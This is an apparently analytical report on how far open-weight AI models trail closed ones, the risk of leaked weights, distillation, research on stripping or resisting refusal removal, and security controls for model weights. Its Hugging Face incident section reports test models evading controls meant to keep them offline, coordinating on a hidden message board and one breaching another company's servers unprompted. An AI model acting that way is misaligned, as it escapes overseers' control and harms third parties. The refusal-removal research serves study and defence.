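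Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

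The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, and then it drops. Measuring the lag on the day of that release therefore gives its lowest value.

The lag at release can also be much shorter than the time a closed model stays ahead. By Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5 became public on about 9 June. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in late July, scored lower than Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on 4 November. Unless another open-weight model passed it earlier, Fable 5 stayed ahead of open-weight models for almost five months, even though K3.1 Pro's lag at release was 64 days.

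The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The estimate comes from *Open-weight models*, the group's running collection of estimates, and covers every day in that period rather than only release days. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the leading closed model was last not clearly better.

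That result depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, and each score is uncertain, so the researchers resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. They counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. When they instead required its best-estimate score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Choices like this one could explain much of the disagreement between published estimates.

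It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 of 6 to 12 months, which suggests that the lag has since shrunk. But Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly less than its figure for early 2026.

### Why the answer depends on the task

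GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a general index, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* Its lag was longer on hacking tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of hacking test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the first as 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

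AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. It is also unclear whether models stall partway through because they lack the hacking skill for a particular step or because they cannot keep a long plan going. Even so, both gaps are mostly shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025.

Epoch AI found a gap of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, when it compared GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, with earlier closed models. This is at the long end of AISI's range, possibly because closed models had improved sharply in the meantime. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it had ever seen when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and it warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar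 jumps.

Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models when the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. In one test, each model had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading closed models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

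These results fit an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that he said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Amodei has a commercial interest in the estimate, and the joint assessment did not convert its scores into a lag in months.

There is less public evidence on biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

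Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can handle, using data from the research nonprofit METR. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trend lines to these results and put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla advocates for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

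| Source | Date (2026) | What the models did | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Many general benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | June | General index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Tasks of increasing length | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
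| Epoch AI | October | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General index | 3 months |

The longer estimates of the lag matter more for judging the risk of a leak, because people who worry about leaked models worry mostly about hacking and biological weapons. An open model can catch up with closed ones in mathematics and programming while remaining well behind in those two areas.

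### Why the true gap is probably wider

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi notes that Moonshot reported all of Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort, which typically uses far more tokens than rival models used in similar tests. Thezvi puts the model at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

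Raschka and Epoch also compare open-weight models only with closed models that outsiders can test, but a developer may have had a stronger model running internally for months. Mythos Preview is a partial example, because only selected companies could use it.

Some test choices may instead overstate the gap. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In the joint test of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An ordinary customer would get less help from the closed models, so for someone trying to misuse a model, the gap may be smaller than the test measured. The joint test is still the right comparison for a leak, because a thief who copied the weights would also escape those safeguards.

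Hobbyists are further behind the frontier than the headline figures imply, because their hardware limits which models they can run. On one general index, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A leak would do little to help hobbyists catch up, because the leaked model would probably also need a server.

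### How distillation works

Part of the reason that open-weight developers can follow so closely is distillation. The developer of the new model, called the student, treats an existing model as a teacher and goes through roughly these steps:

1. Staff collect a large number of prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and requests to use other software.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, including any reasoning and intermediate steps it displays.
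3. They throw out bad answers. For programming tasks they can do this automatically, by running the code.
4. They train the student to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the training program gives the student a prompt *x* and the teacher's answer, one token at a time. For each token *yₜ*, it computes the probability *p* that the student assigned to that token, and it adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total of −log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*…*yₜ₋₁*). The total is small when the student would have produced nearly the same answer by itself. Someone with full access to the teacher could also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the other possible tokens, which contain more information per answer. Closed developers don't usually give customers all of these probabilities.

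Distillation works well for teaching a model how to break up a problem, check its work, use tools and lay out an answer. It works less well for broad knowledge, because the student model sees only what the teacher model wrote in reply to the chosen prompts. Consistent with this, Thezvi judged Kimi K3 closer to the frontier in the later stages of training, where distillation helps most, than in the first and most expensive stage, where a model learns from a huge body of text.

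A model distilled from a closed one also cannot learn from answers the closed model refuses to give. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results at exploiting flaws. This is plausible, since closed models block many requests for attack code. But Kimi K3 could also have done badly at this hard task because it is weaker overall, and GLM-5.2 did even worse.

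### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, which the company had previewed six days earlier. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that he described the distillation as large-scale. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He called distillation a legitimate way to make smaller models but objected to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale.

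Moonshot had not responded when NDTV published its report. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) found no official comment from Moonshot, Anthropic or the Chinese embassy either. Kratsios said the government had information about the distillation but did not publish it with the accusation, so outsiders have had to argue from timing and test results.

Moonshot had little time to train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs. ASCII.jp dates Fable 5's release to 1 July, only 15 days before the preview of Kimi K3, and reports doubts that Moonshot could have distilled it on a large scale so quickly. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was public by 9 June, which would have given Moonshot 37 days. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed, without offering proof, that Moonshot was already evaluating Kimi K3 internally in April or May. Even if that is true, a developer can still train a model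 on new examples in the last weeks of development. The short window makes it unlikely that Fable 5 shaped most of Kimi K3, but does not rule out some late distillation.

Thezvi concluded that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3's gains but was "nothing close to the whole story". He attributed many of the gains to size, since Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model so far. He also noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. An unusually large boost from Fable 5 should have put it above the trend, although earlier distillation may have helped to set that trend.

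If Kratsios is right, Moonshot got some of Fable 5's ability through the same kind of access customers have. No one accused Moonshot of taking weights.

### How many months a leak would add

If a closed model leaks before an equally capable open-weight model is released, the public gets extra time with a model of that ability and no supervision. The extra time is the gap between the leak and the open-weight release. For example, if the closed model leaks two months after its release and the open-weight model arrives seven months after that same release, the leak adds five months. If the open-weight model lags by only three months, the same leak adds one month. If the open-weight model arrives before the leak, the leak adds no time.

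| When the closed model leaks | 3-month lag | 5-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| On the day of release | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 2 months after release | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months |
| 4 months after release | None | 1 month | 3 months |
| 7 months after release | None | None | None |

The relevant lag for a leak is the time until an open-weight model passes the leaked model. For Fable 5 that was probably almost five months, so a leak two months after its release would have made its level of capability available nearly three months early. For hacking alone, the difference might have been larger. Nobody can know the lag for a current model in advance, and the published figures describe leads that have already ended.

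Measuring the gap in months may also understate the difference in ability. In July, thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now", because models improve more in a month than they used to. A five-month lead in 2026 can therefore mean a bigger difference in ability than a five-month lead in 2023.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a leaked model is as easy to use as a published one, although takedown requests and the lack of reputable hosts would keep some people from using it.

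AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. A leak shortens that time. In the first example, defenders who expected seven months would get two. That could be a serious loss for organisations slow to install updates, as WannaCry's victims were.

### When the sum gives the wrong answer

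Counting the lag from a closed model's release date misleads most clearly when the model is unreleased. A developer may finish a model months before releasing it, or never release it. Until release, other companies can't distil it, and defenders outside the developer have no chance to prepare. If a model leaks three months before its planned release, the leak puts it in outside hands three months plus the full lag before openly available models would match it.

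Developers may also keep versions of a model that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, for example for testing. Such a copy would be convenient for criminals. But trained refusals are easy to remove, and AISI found that the open-weight models it tested hardly refused anyway, so this exception probably matters less than it seems to.

A more important exception is an ability that open-weight developers deliberately leave out, which they can do by removing dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, though one attempt to do the same for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did not work. If every open-weight developer filtered its data successfully, an open-weight model could match a leaked one on general tests and still know far less about pathogens. The lag for that ability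 could then last indefinitely, and a leak could make it public years sooner.

A leak might also shorten the lag for later open-weight models. Anyone could distil the leaked copy without facing filters or account bans, or train it further and publish the result. The calculation covers only the leaked model, so it leaves out any such effect.

### What could lengthen the lag

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions on advanced chips could slow their development. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls, and had used others in Thailand. If so, Kimi K3 reached its level partly because the controls were not fully effective, and stricter enforcement could widen the gap with closed models. Any effect would take time to appear, because developers can keep using the chips they already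 have.

Better detection of distillation could have a similar effect, as could a training method that open-weight developers cannot easily copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which developers see much less of when their models run on other people's computers. Size may also become a limit. Thezvi thought Moonshot had gained a lot by making Kimi K3 so large, but would not be able to do so again for a while.

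The lag would grow fastest if the leading developers stopped publishing weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but it offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only as a hosted service, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model released twelve days later, scored 152.

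Raschka's figures suggest that the lag would have been about six months instead of three if the Chinese developers had published nothing recent and Ergo had been the best open-weight model on 3 December. A leak two months after a closed model's release would then have added around four months of unsupervised availability instead of one.

Other developments could shorten the lag. Mozilla notes that a major American developer returned to publishing weights in the summer of 2026. It also estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That seems unlikely while some open-weight developers still train their models on closed models' answers, since those models would have to keep improving at the same pace after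 passing the ones that supplied the answers.

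## What people can do, and have done, with models no one supervises

Anyone can retrain a downloaded model, so the version people later run may be much more dangerous than the one its developer tested. Researchers have measured the difference by attacking open-weight models. Records of real misuse are less complete, because often only the user sees what a private copy produces.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

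Before OpenAI published two language models called gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that other developers had reported how often a new open-weight model refused harmful requests. Those figures apply only to the released version, which an attacker can change.

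The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning skills and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% while it kept its general ability. They also trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

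They then compared it with three other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
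| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |
| Outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both at 0% without hints | Not compared |

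The biology scores rose mainly because the model no longer refused and could use the browser. On the long-answer questions, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat a rough expert score of 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled tools or gave up too early, and more practice at hacking puzzles did not fix that.

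Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would add only a little to what existing open-weight models offered, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. Their comparison could overstate or understate the added risk. They gave the other open-weight models no extra training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. But their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, so a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. The tests measure how well a model answers questions and solves exercises, which is only indirect evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack with it.

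OpenAI wanted to release the model it was judging, so it asked outsiders to check its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR found that the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. Its remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for its High level. OpenAI replied that it had set biology thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise.

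The results also depend on what kind of attacker the researchers assumed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this assumption vague, which makes their tests hard to interpret or compare. Wallace and colleagues stated theirs, but it excludes better-funded groups. METR's example of one such group is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

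The hacking results are already out of date. No model in the 2025 study got through a simulated network without hints. Kimi K3, released eleven months after gpt-oss, finished one of its ten simulated attacks on a company's network, though the two tests differ.

### How easily refusals come off

A model gains most of its knowledge early in training and learns to refuse near the end. Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a small amount of further training can undo the refusal training.

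In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that complied specifically and convincingly. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%, because some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but could no longer answer properly.

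Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack on it. Greater size did not prevent this, since two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.88 and 0.93.

Five of the 21 were versions that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The best of these defences lowered a model's worst score by 0.12, but it also lowered its score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18. A developer would be unlikely to accept that trade-off.

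Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences on three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks. One did much better against a deliberately weakened attack, cutting the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may still help prevent accidents, because retraining on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

A model's refusals can fail even when no one has changed its weights. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard, working for a week with only written prompts, got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to write about bombs, chemical weapons and assassinations. Closed models have this weakness too, but the companies that host them can add filters once they learn of a new trick. Mindgard's demonstration is weaker evidence of danger than the gpt-oss study, because a model can write detailed instructions that are wrong.

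### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because a model cannot provide information it never learned, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing dangerous subjects from the training data would protect a model for longer than teaching it to refuse.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. If a document contained two or more, a small language model checked whether it was about the subject. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

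The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and one on all the data, and tested them with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Many of the original questions were easy to guess (always choosing the longest answer scored 46%), so the researchers also used harder versions. On one of these, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

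To see how long the gap would last, the researchers retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid another defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a trained model processes dangerous subjects.

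This retraining took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At the median rent for newer GPUs in November 2026, that would cost about $185, which would hardly deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the set of documents and questions they used, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore helps most against people who lack expertise in the subject, who would also gain the most from an expert model.

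The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well, as did unfiltered models, when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence worked against retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has found the right passage can also read it without a model. But if the passage is hard to understand, a capable model could explain it.

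OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology. This is probably because a model can learn most of what a large dataset contains from half of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering depend heavily on how developers do it, and note that many do not publish how much they removed.

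Filtering training data also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that filtering can reliably keep models from learning a complex scientific field but does not remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas abusive language requires no special knowledge.

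Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that knew nothing about attacks would be of little use to a company trying to understand one. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the knowledge attackers need from the knowledge defenders need.

All of these filtering results come from fairly small models. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related material that the filter let through. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were also not trained as chat assistants.

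### Models with removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to keep such knowledge in separate parts of a model that a developer can remove.

The researchers gave the model small additional modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. During training, text about virology always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared part of the network. Switching off that module after training removed much of what the model had learned about virology. One training run could therefore produce models with different sets of knowledge, whereas filtering the training data would need a separate run for each set.

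The researchers scored a model's knowledge of a subject against what an ordinary model knew at different points in its training. A score of 0.6 means the model knew as much as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through, and a score of 1 means it knew as much as the fully trained one. When all the training data was accurately labeled, the modular models closely matched models trained on filtered data. When half the data had no labels, removing modules cut the score on unwanted subjects to 0.60, while filtering cut it only to 0.85. That difference could matter in practice, because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

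Much of the 0.60 score probably reflects general skill with language, which helps a model predict text on any subject, rather than the knowledge that is supposed to be gone. The gap between reduced and full models also widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Roland and colleagues tested the reduced models against much weaker attacks than O'Brien and colleagues used, retraining them on about half a million tokens rather than 300 million. The reduced models resisted about as well as filtered ones, but this doesn't show that they would withstand the longer retraining.

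It was also unclear whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would spread the removed knowledge back into the shared part. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that this did not happen with a related design. The developer moves hazardous knowledge into particular "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, cuts them out before public release, and keeps the full version for authorised users.

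A developer can make an open release safer by removing parts of the model before publishing it. This does much less to protect against a leak of the full model, since the leaked copy would include those parts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar split for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The full version would still need guarding, though fewer machines and employees might have to handle it.

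### Abuse imagery

The clearest record of harm from open-weight models involves images. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed. They give no count of images or victims. People also use image generators to make fake sexual images of adults, as 4chan users did with the leaked copy of Stable Diffusion.

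Open image generators suit this kind of abuse because many run on a gaming computer, without an account that a host could close, and people can retrain them on new pictures and share the result.

This abuse is also easier to record than most misuse of language models. The pictures are often illegal in themselves, and analysts can count the ones they find without knowing who made them. They usually can't tell from a fraudulent email or piece of malicious code which model wrote it, if any did.

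### Language models without refusals

CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models that someone has modified to stop them refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version.

The number is a poor measure of harm. It counts uploads, and people often upload one model several times in different sizes and formats. It also doesn't show how many people downloaded a model or why. Some people download these models for help with violent fiction or security research, and others because they are tired of models that refuse harmless questions.

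The listings do show that people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove the refusals themselves. As Tse and colleagues point out, once one person has shared a modified version, many others can use it. Developers should therefore not count on the skill needed to retrain a model as a barrier for long.

There is less evidence of what people then do with these models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models retrained specifically for malicious tasks, but the existence of such a model does not show that anyone has used it in an attack. The claim that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models remains an allegation.

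Companies that host closed models have documented several cases of misuse. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI reports of people using language models to write phishing messages and attack code. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented attack by AI models in this record happened during a company's test of its own models, and involved no criminal or open-weight attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with fewer safeguards than its public products, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

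An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Although nobody had told it to attack the company, it took control of servers there and obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI, which sorted real warnings from routine ones. Its staff then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading closed models through their commercial interfaces. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they contained real attack commands. The company did not name the models, but CBS News identifies Claude Opus and Fable among them.

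The investigators turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. In a later technical account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says that open-weight models helped it decode most of the commands that the attacking models had disguised.

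Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. But its account is specific, and OpenAI contributed to the later report, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A closed provider could avoid the problem by checking who its customers are and relaxing filters for security teams, though a team under attack can't wait long for approval.

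Not every victim could do what Hugging Face did. According to Forkast, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 372 GB, so a small company would need to rent a suitable server. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model before an attack. This case shows that open weights can help defenders when closed models will not, but one case is not enough to determine whether open weights help defenders more than attackers.

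When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its research model, after a security alert led it to examine its own systems, and then isolated the model's weights. No developer could have made that link or isolated the weights if a stranger had been running a private copy.

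OpenAI's supervision was far from perfect. The alert came almost a week after the intrusion ended, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed signs of the message board in late May. The models were also running under reduced safeguards, as a leaked copy would be. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable ability soon.

### Why low counts for open models prove little

Suppose people misuse closed and open-weight language models 1,000 times each in a year. If the public learns of one in five closed-model cases and one in a hundred open-weight cases, the record will contain 200 closed-model cases and 10 open-weight ones. A reader could easily conclude that criminals used closed models twenty times as often.

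No one knows how misuse is really divided between open and closed models, but the public record almost certainly overrepresents closed models, because their developers have logs to search. Even the record for closed models is incomplete, because the companies that host them choose which cases to publish.

Few cases of misuse have been recorded, which could mean that misuse is rare or that it is common but nobody traces it. It may be rare because criminals prefer closed models, which are better and easier to use, and put up with some refusals.

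Experiments avoid this problem because researchers see everything the model does, but experiments cannot show how many people would try the same thing. They can overstate the danger by giving the attacker skilled staff, clean data and no risk of arrest, or understate it because many of them used models much smaller than those people can now download. The gpt-oss study comes closest to testing a leading open-weight model, and it is more than a year old.

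The experiments are the better guide to what a leaked copy could do. The model's refusals would offer little protection. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data would offer more, but a company that sells its best model to scientists and security firms has a strong reason to leave that knowledge in.

Better estimates of how often people misuse open models would have to come from sources other than the developers. Police can examine the computers they seize, and security companies sometimes recover an attacker's files, as Hugging Face did. Tracing models after release is an unsolved technical problem, according to Casper and colleagues.

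## Access controls that reduce the risk of a leak

A developer cannot take back leaked weights, so most protection has to come before a leak. The known leaks and breaches came mainly from ordinary weaknesses, such as an archive left open on the internet or too many people holding a copy, and most of these weaknesses have standard fixes. Keeping out capable state attackers takes stronger measures that change how researchers work every day.

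### Controls that answer the known failures

LLaMA, miqu and probably Stable Diffusion leaked from copies that outsiders held. The simplest remedy is hosted access, which the two senators suggested to Meta. But it rules out some research, and some customers insist on running a model on their own machines to keep their data private.

A developer that hands out copies of a model can mark each one. A model works almost as well after tiny changes to its weights, so the developer can nudge a few thousand weights up or down in a different pattern for each recipient. Thirty nudges allow about a billion patterns (2³⁰), and the rest repeat the pattern in case some are lost. If a copy turns up online, the developer compares it with the original and looks up whose pattern it carries. But rounding the weights to 4 bits can erase small nudges, further training blurs them, and two recipients who compare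 their copies can see where the marks are.

Marking copies may discourage a leak if recipients know about the marks and have something to lose, but it can't bring a leaked copy back. Mistral had watermarked miqu, and an employee of its customer uploaded the model anyway. A mark identifies the customer but not the employee, unless the customer keeps good records of its own. Developers can also mark internal copies so that an investigator can tell which server a stolen copy came from.

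NovelAI's hackers apparently reached the company's ordinary code storage, and Anthropic left the Claude Code archive where outsiders could download it. To prevent this kind of loss, a company first needs a central inventory of its weights, because securing one copy does not protect a forgotten copy elsewhere. RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops, and regularly searching the company's network for stray copies. At SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, a company keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make new copies themselves. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new copy.

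The Discord group that used Mythos got in through a contractor and reportedly guessed the model's web address. A guessed address is useless if the server checks whether each account is allowed to use the model it requests. Developers can also give contractors a separate environment that contains only what their job requires, and set their access to expire unless someone renews it, so that no manager has to remember to remove it when the work ends. At SL3, RAND would bar outside services from accessing the weights and require any supplier that handles other sensitive material to meet the developer's own security standard.

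An employee like Linwei Ding, who needed Google's confidential files for his job, is harder to guard against. One safeguard is to require a second person's approval. Anthropic (2025) says that its employees need a physical security key, a stated reason and a colleague's authorisation to access the weights, and that the permission then expires.

Nevo's example of 50 employees, each 98% likely to be honest, gives a rough idea of how much it helps to require a second employee's approval. The chance that at least one employee is a thief is 64%, but the chance that at least two are thieves is about 26%. If the system picks the approver at random and each thief gets one try, the chance of a successful theft falls to about 2%. Real approvers are less reliable, since an honest colleague may believe a false reason or approve requests out of habit.

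An attacker who has taken over two employees' computers could also propose a change to the software that guards the weights and approve it overnight. For SL4, RAND suggests delaying any such change by at least 24 hours so that other staff have time to see it. Colleagues can also help by spotting warning signs in an employee's behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

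Anthropic published the source of Claude Code twice because its release process depended on someone remembering a step. RAND advises companies to enforce rules through software wherever they can. As an example of what happens when rules aren't enforced this way, it cites the millions of emails meant for the US military (.mil) that people sent to addresses in Mali (.ml). A release program can check files against a list of permitted ones and stop if it finds any others. For weights, even a crude limit on file size would work, because nothing else in a routine update is likely to be a terabyte.

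### Using weights without reading them

Most employees who work with a model need only its results, not the files themselves. RAND therefore recommends that at SL3 even authorised staff be unable to read the weights directly, and describes three alternatives.

In the first approach, staff use a small set of functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, a function takes text and returns text. For researchers who train the model further, one function returns the output of the model's last layer, and another works backwards through the model from errors in that output, as training does. The team has to check these functions carefully, because even if a function returns only a single weight, a program could call it a trillion times and copy the model.

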